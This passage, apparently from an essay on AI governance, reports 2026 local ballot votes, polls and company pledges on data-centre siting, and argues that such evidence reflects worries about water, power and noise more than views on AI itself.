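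Unlike the people an AI model affects, residents can sometimes refuse a project. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five complete bans. In Grove City, Ohio, they required a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity and water use.

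Paying residents doesn't seem to help much. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes an October poll of 2,500 registered voters, most of whom said no one-time payment would make them accept a data centre nearby. When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, they compared the offer to a bribe. The Facility Siting Credo had warned about this reaction in 1991.

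Microsoft said in March that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI in the week of the November elections. But Saxena notes that these pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

All this evidence concerns buildings, so it can't show how people would react to a different way of releasing models. Residents worry about water, electricity, noise and the fuel for backup generators, and they would have the same worries whatever the computers were used for. Opinions of data centres and of AI can also change separately. In the Annenberg centre's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply between early 2026 and the summer, while general views of AI hardly changed. Some people may vote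 against a data centre because they distrust AI companies and have no other chance to vote on AI, but in the ballot results their votes look the same as those of people who simply don't want the noise.
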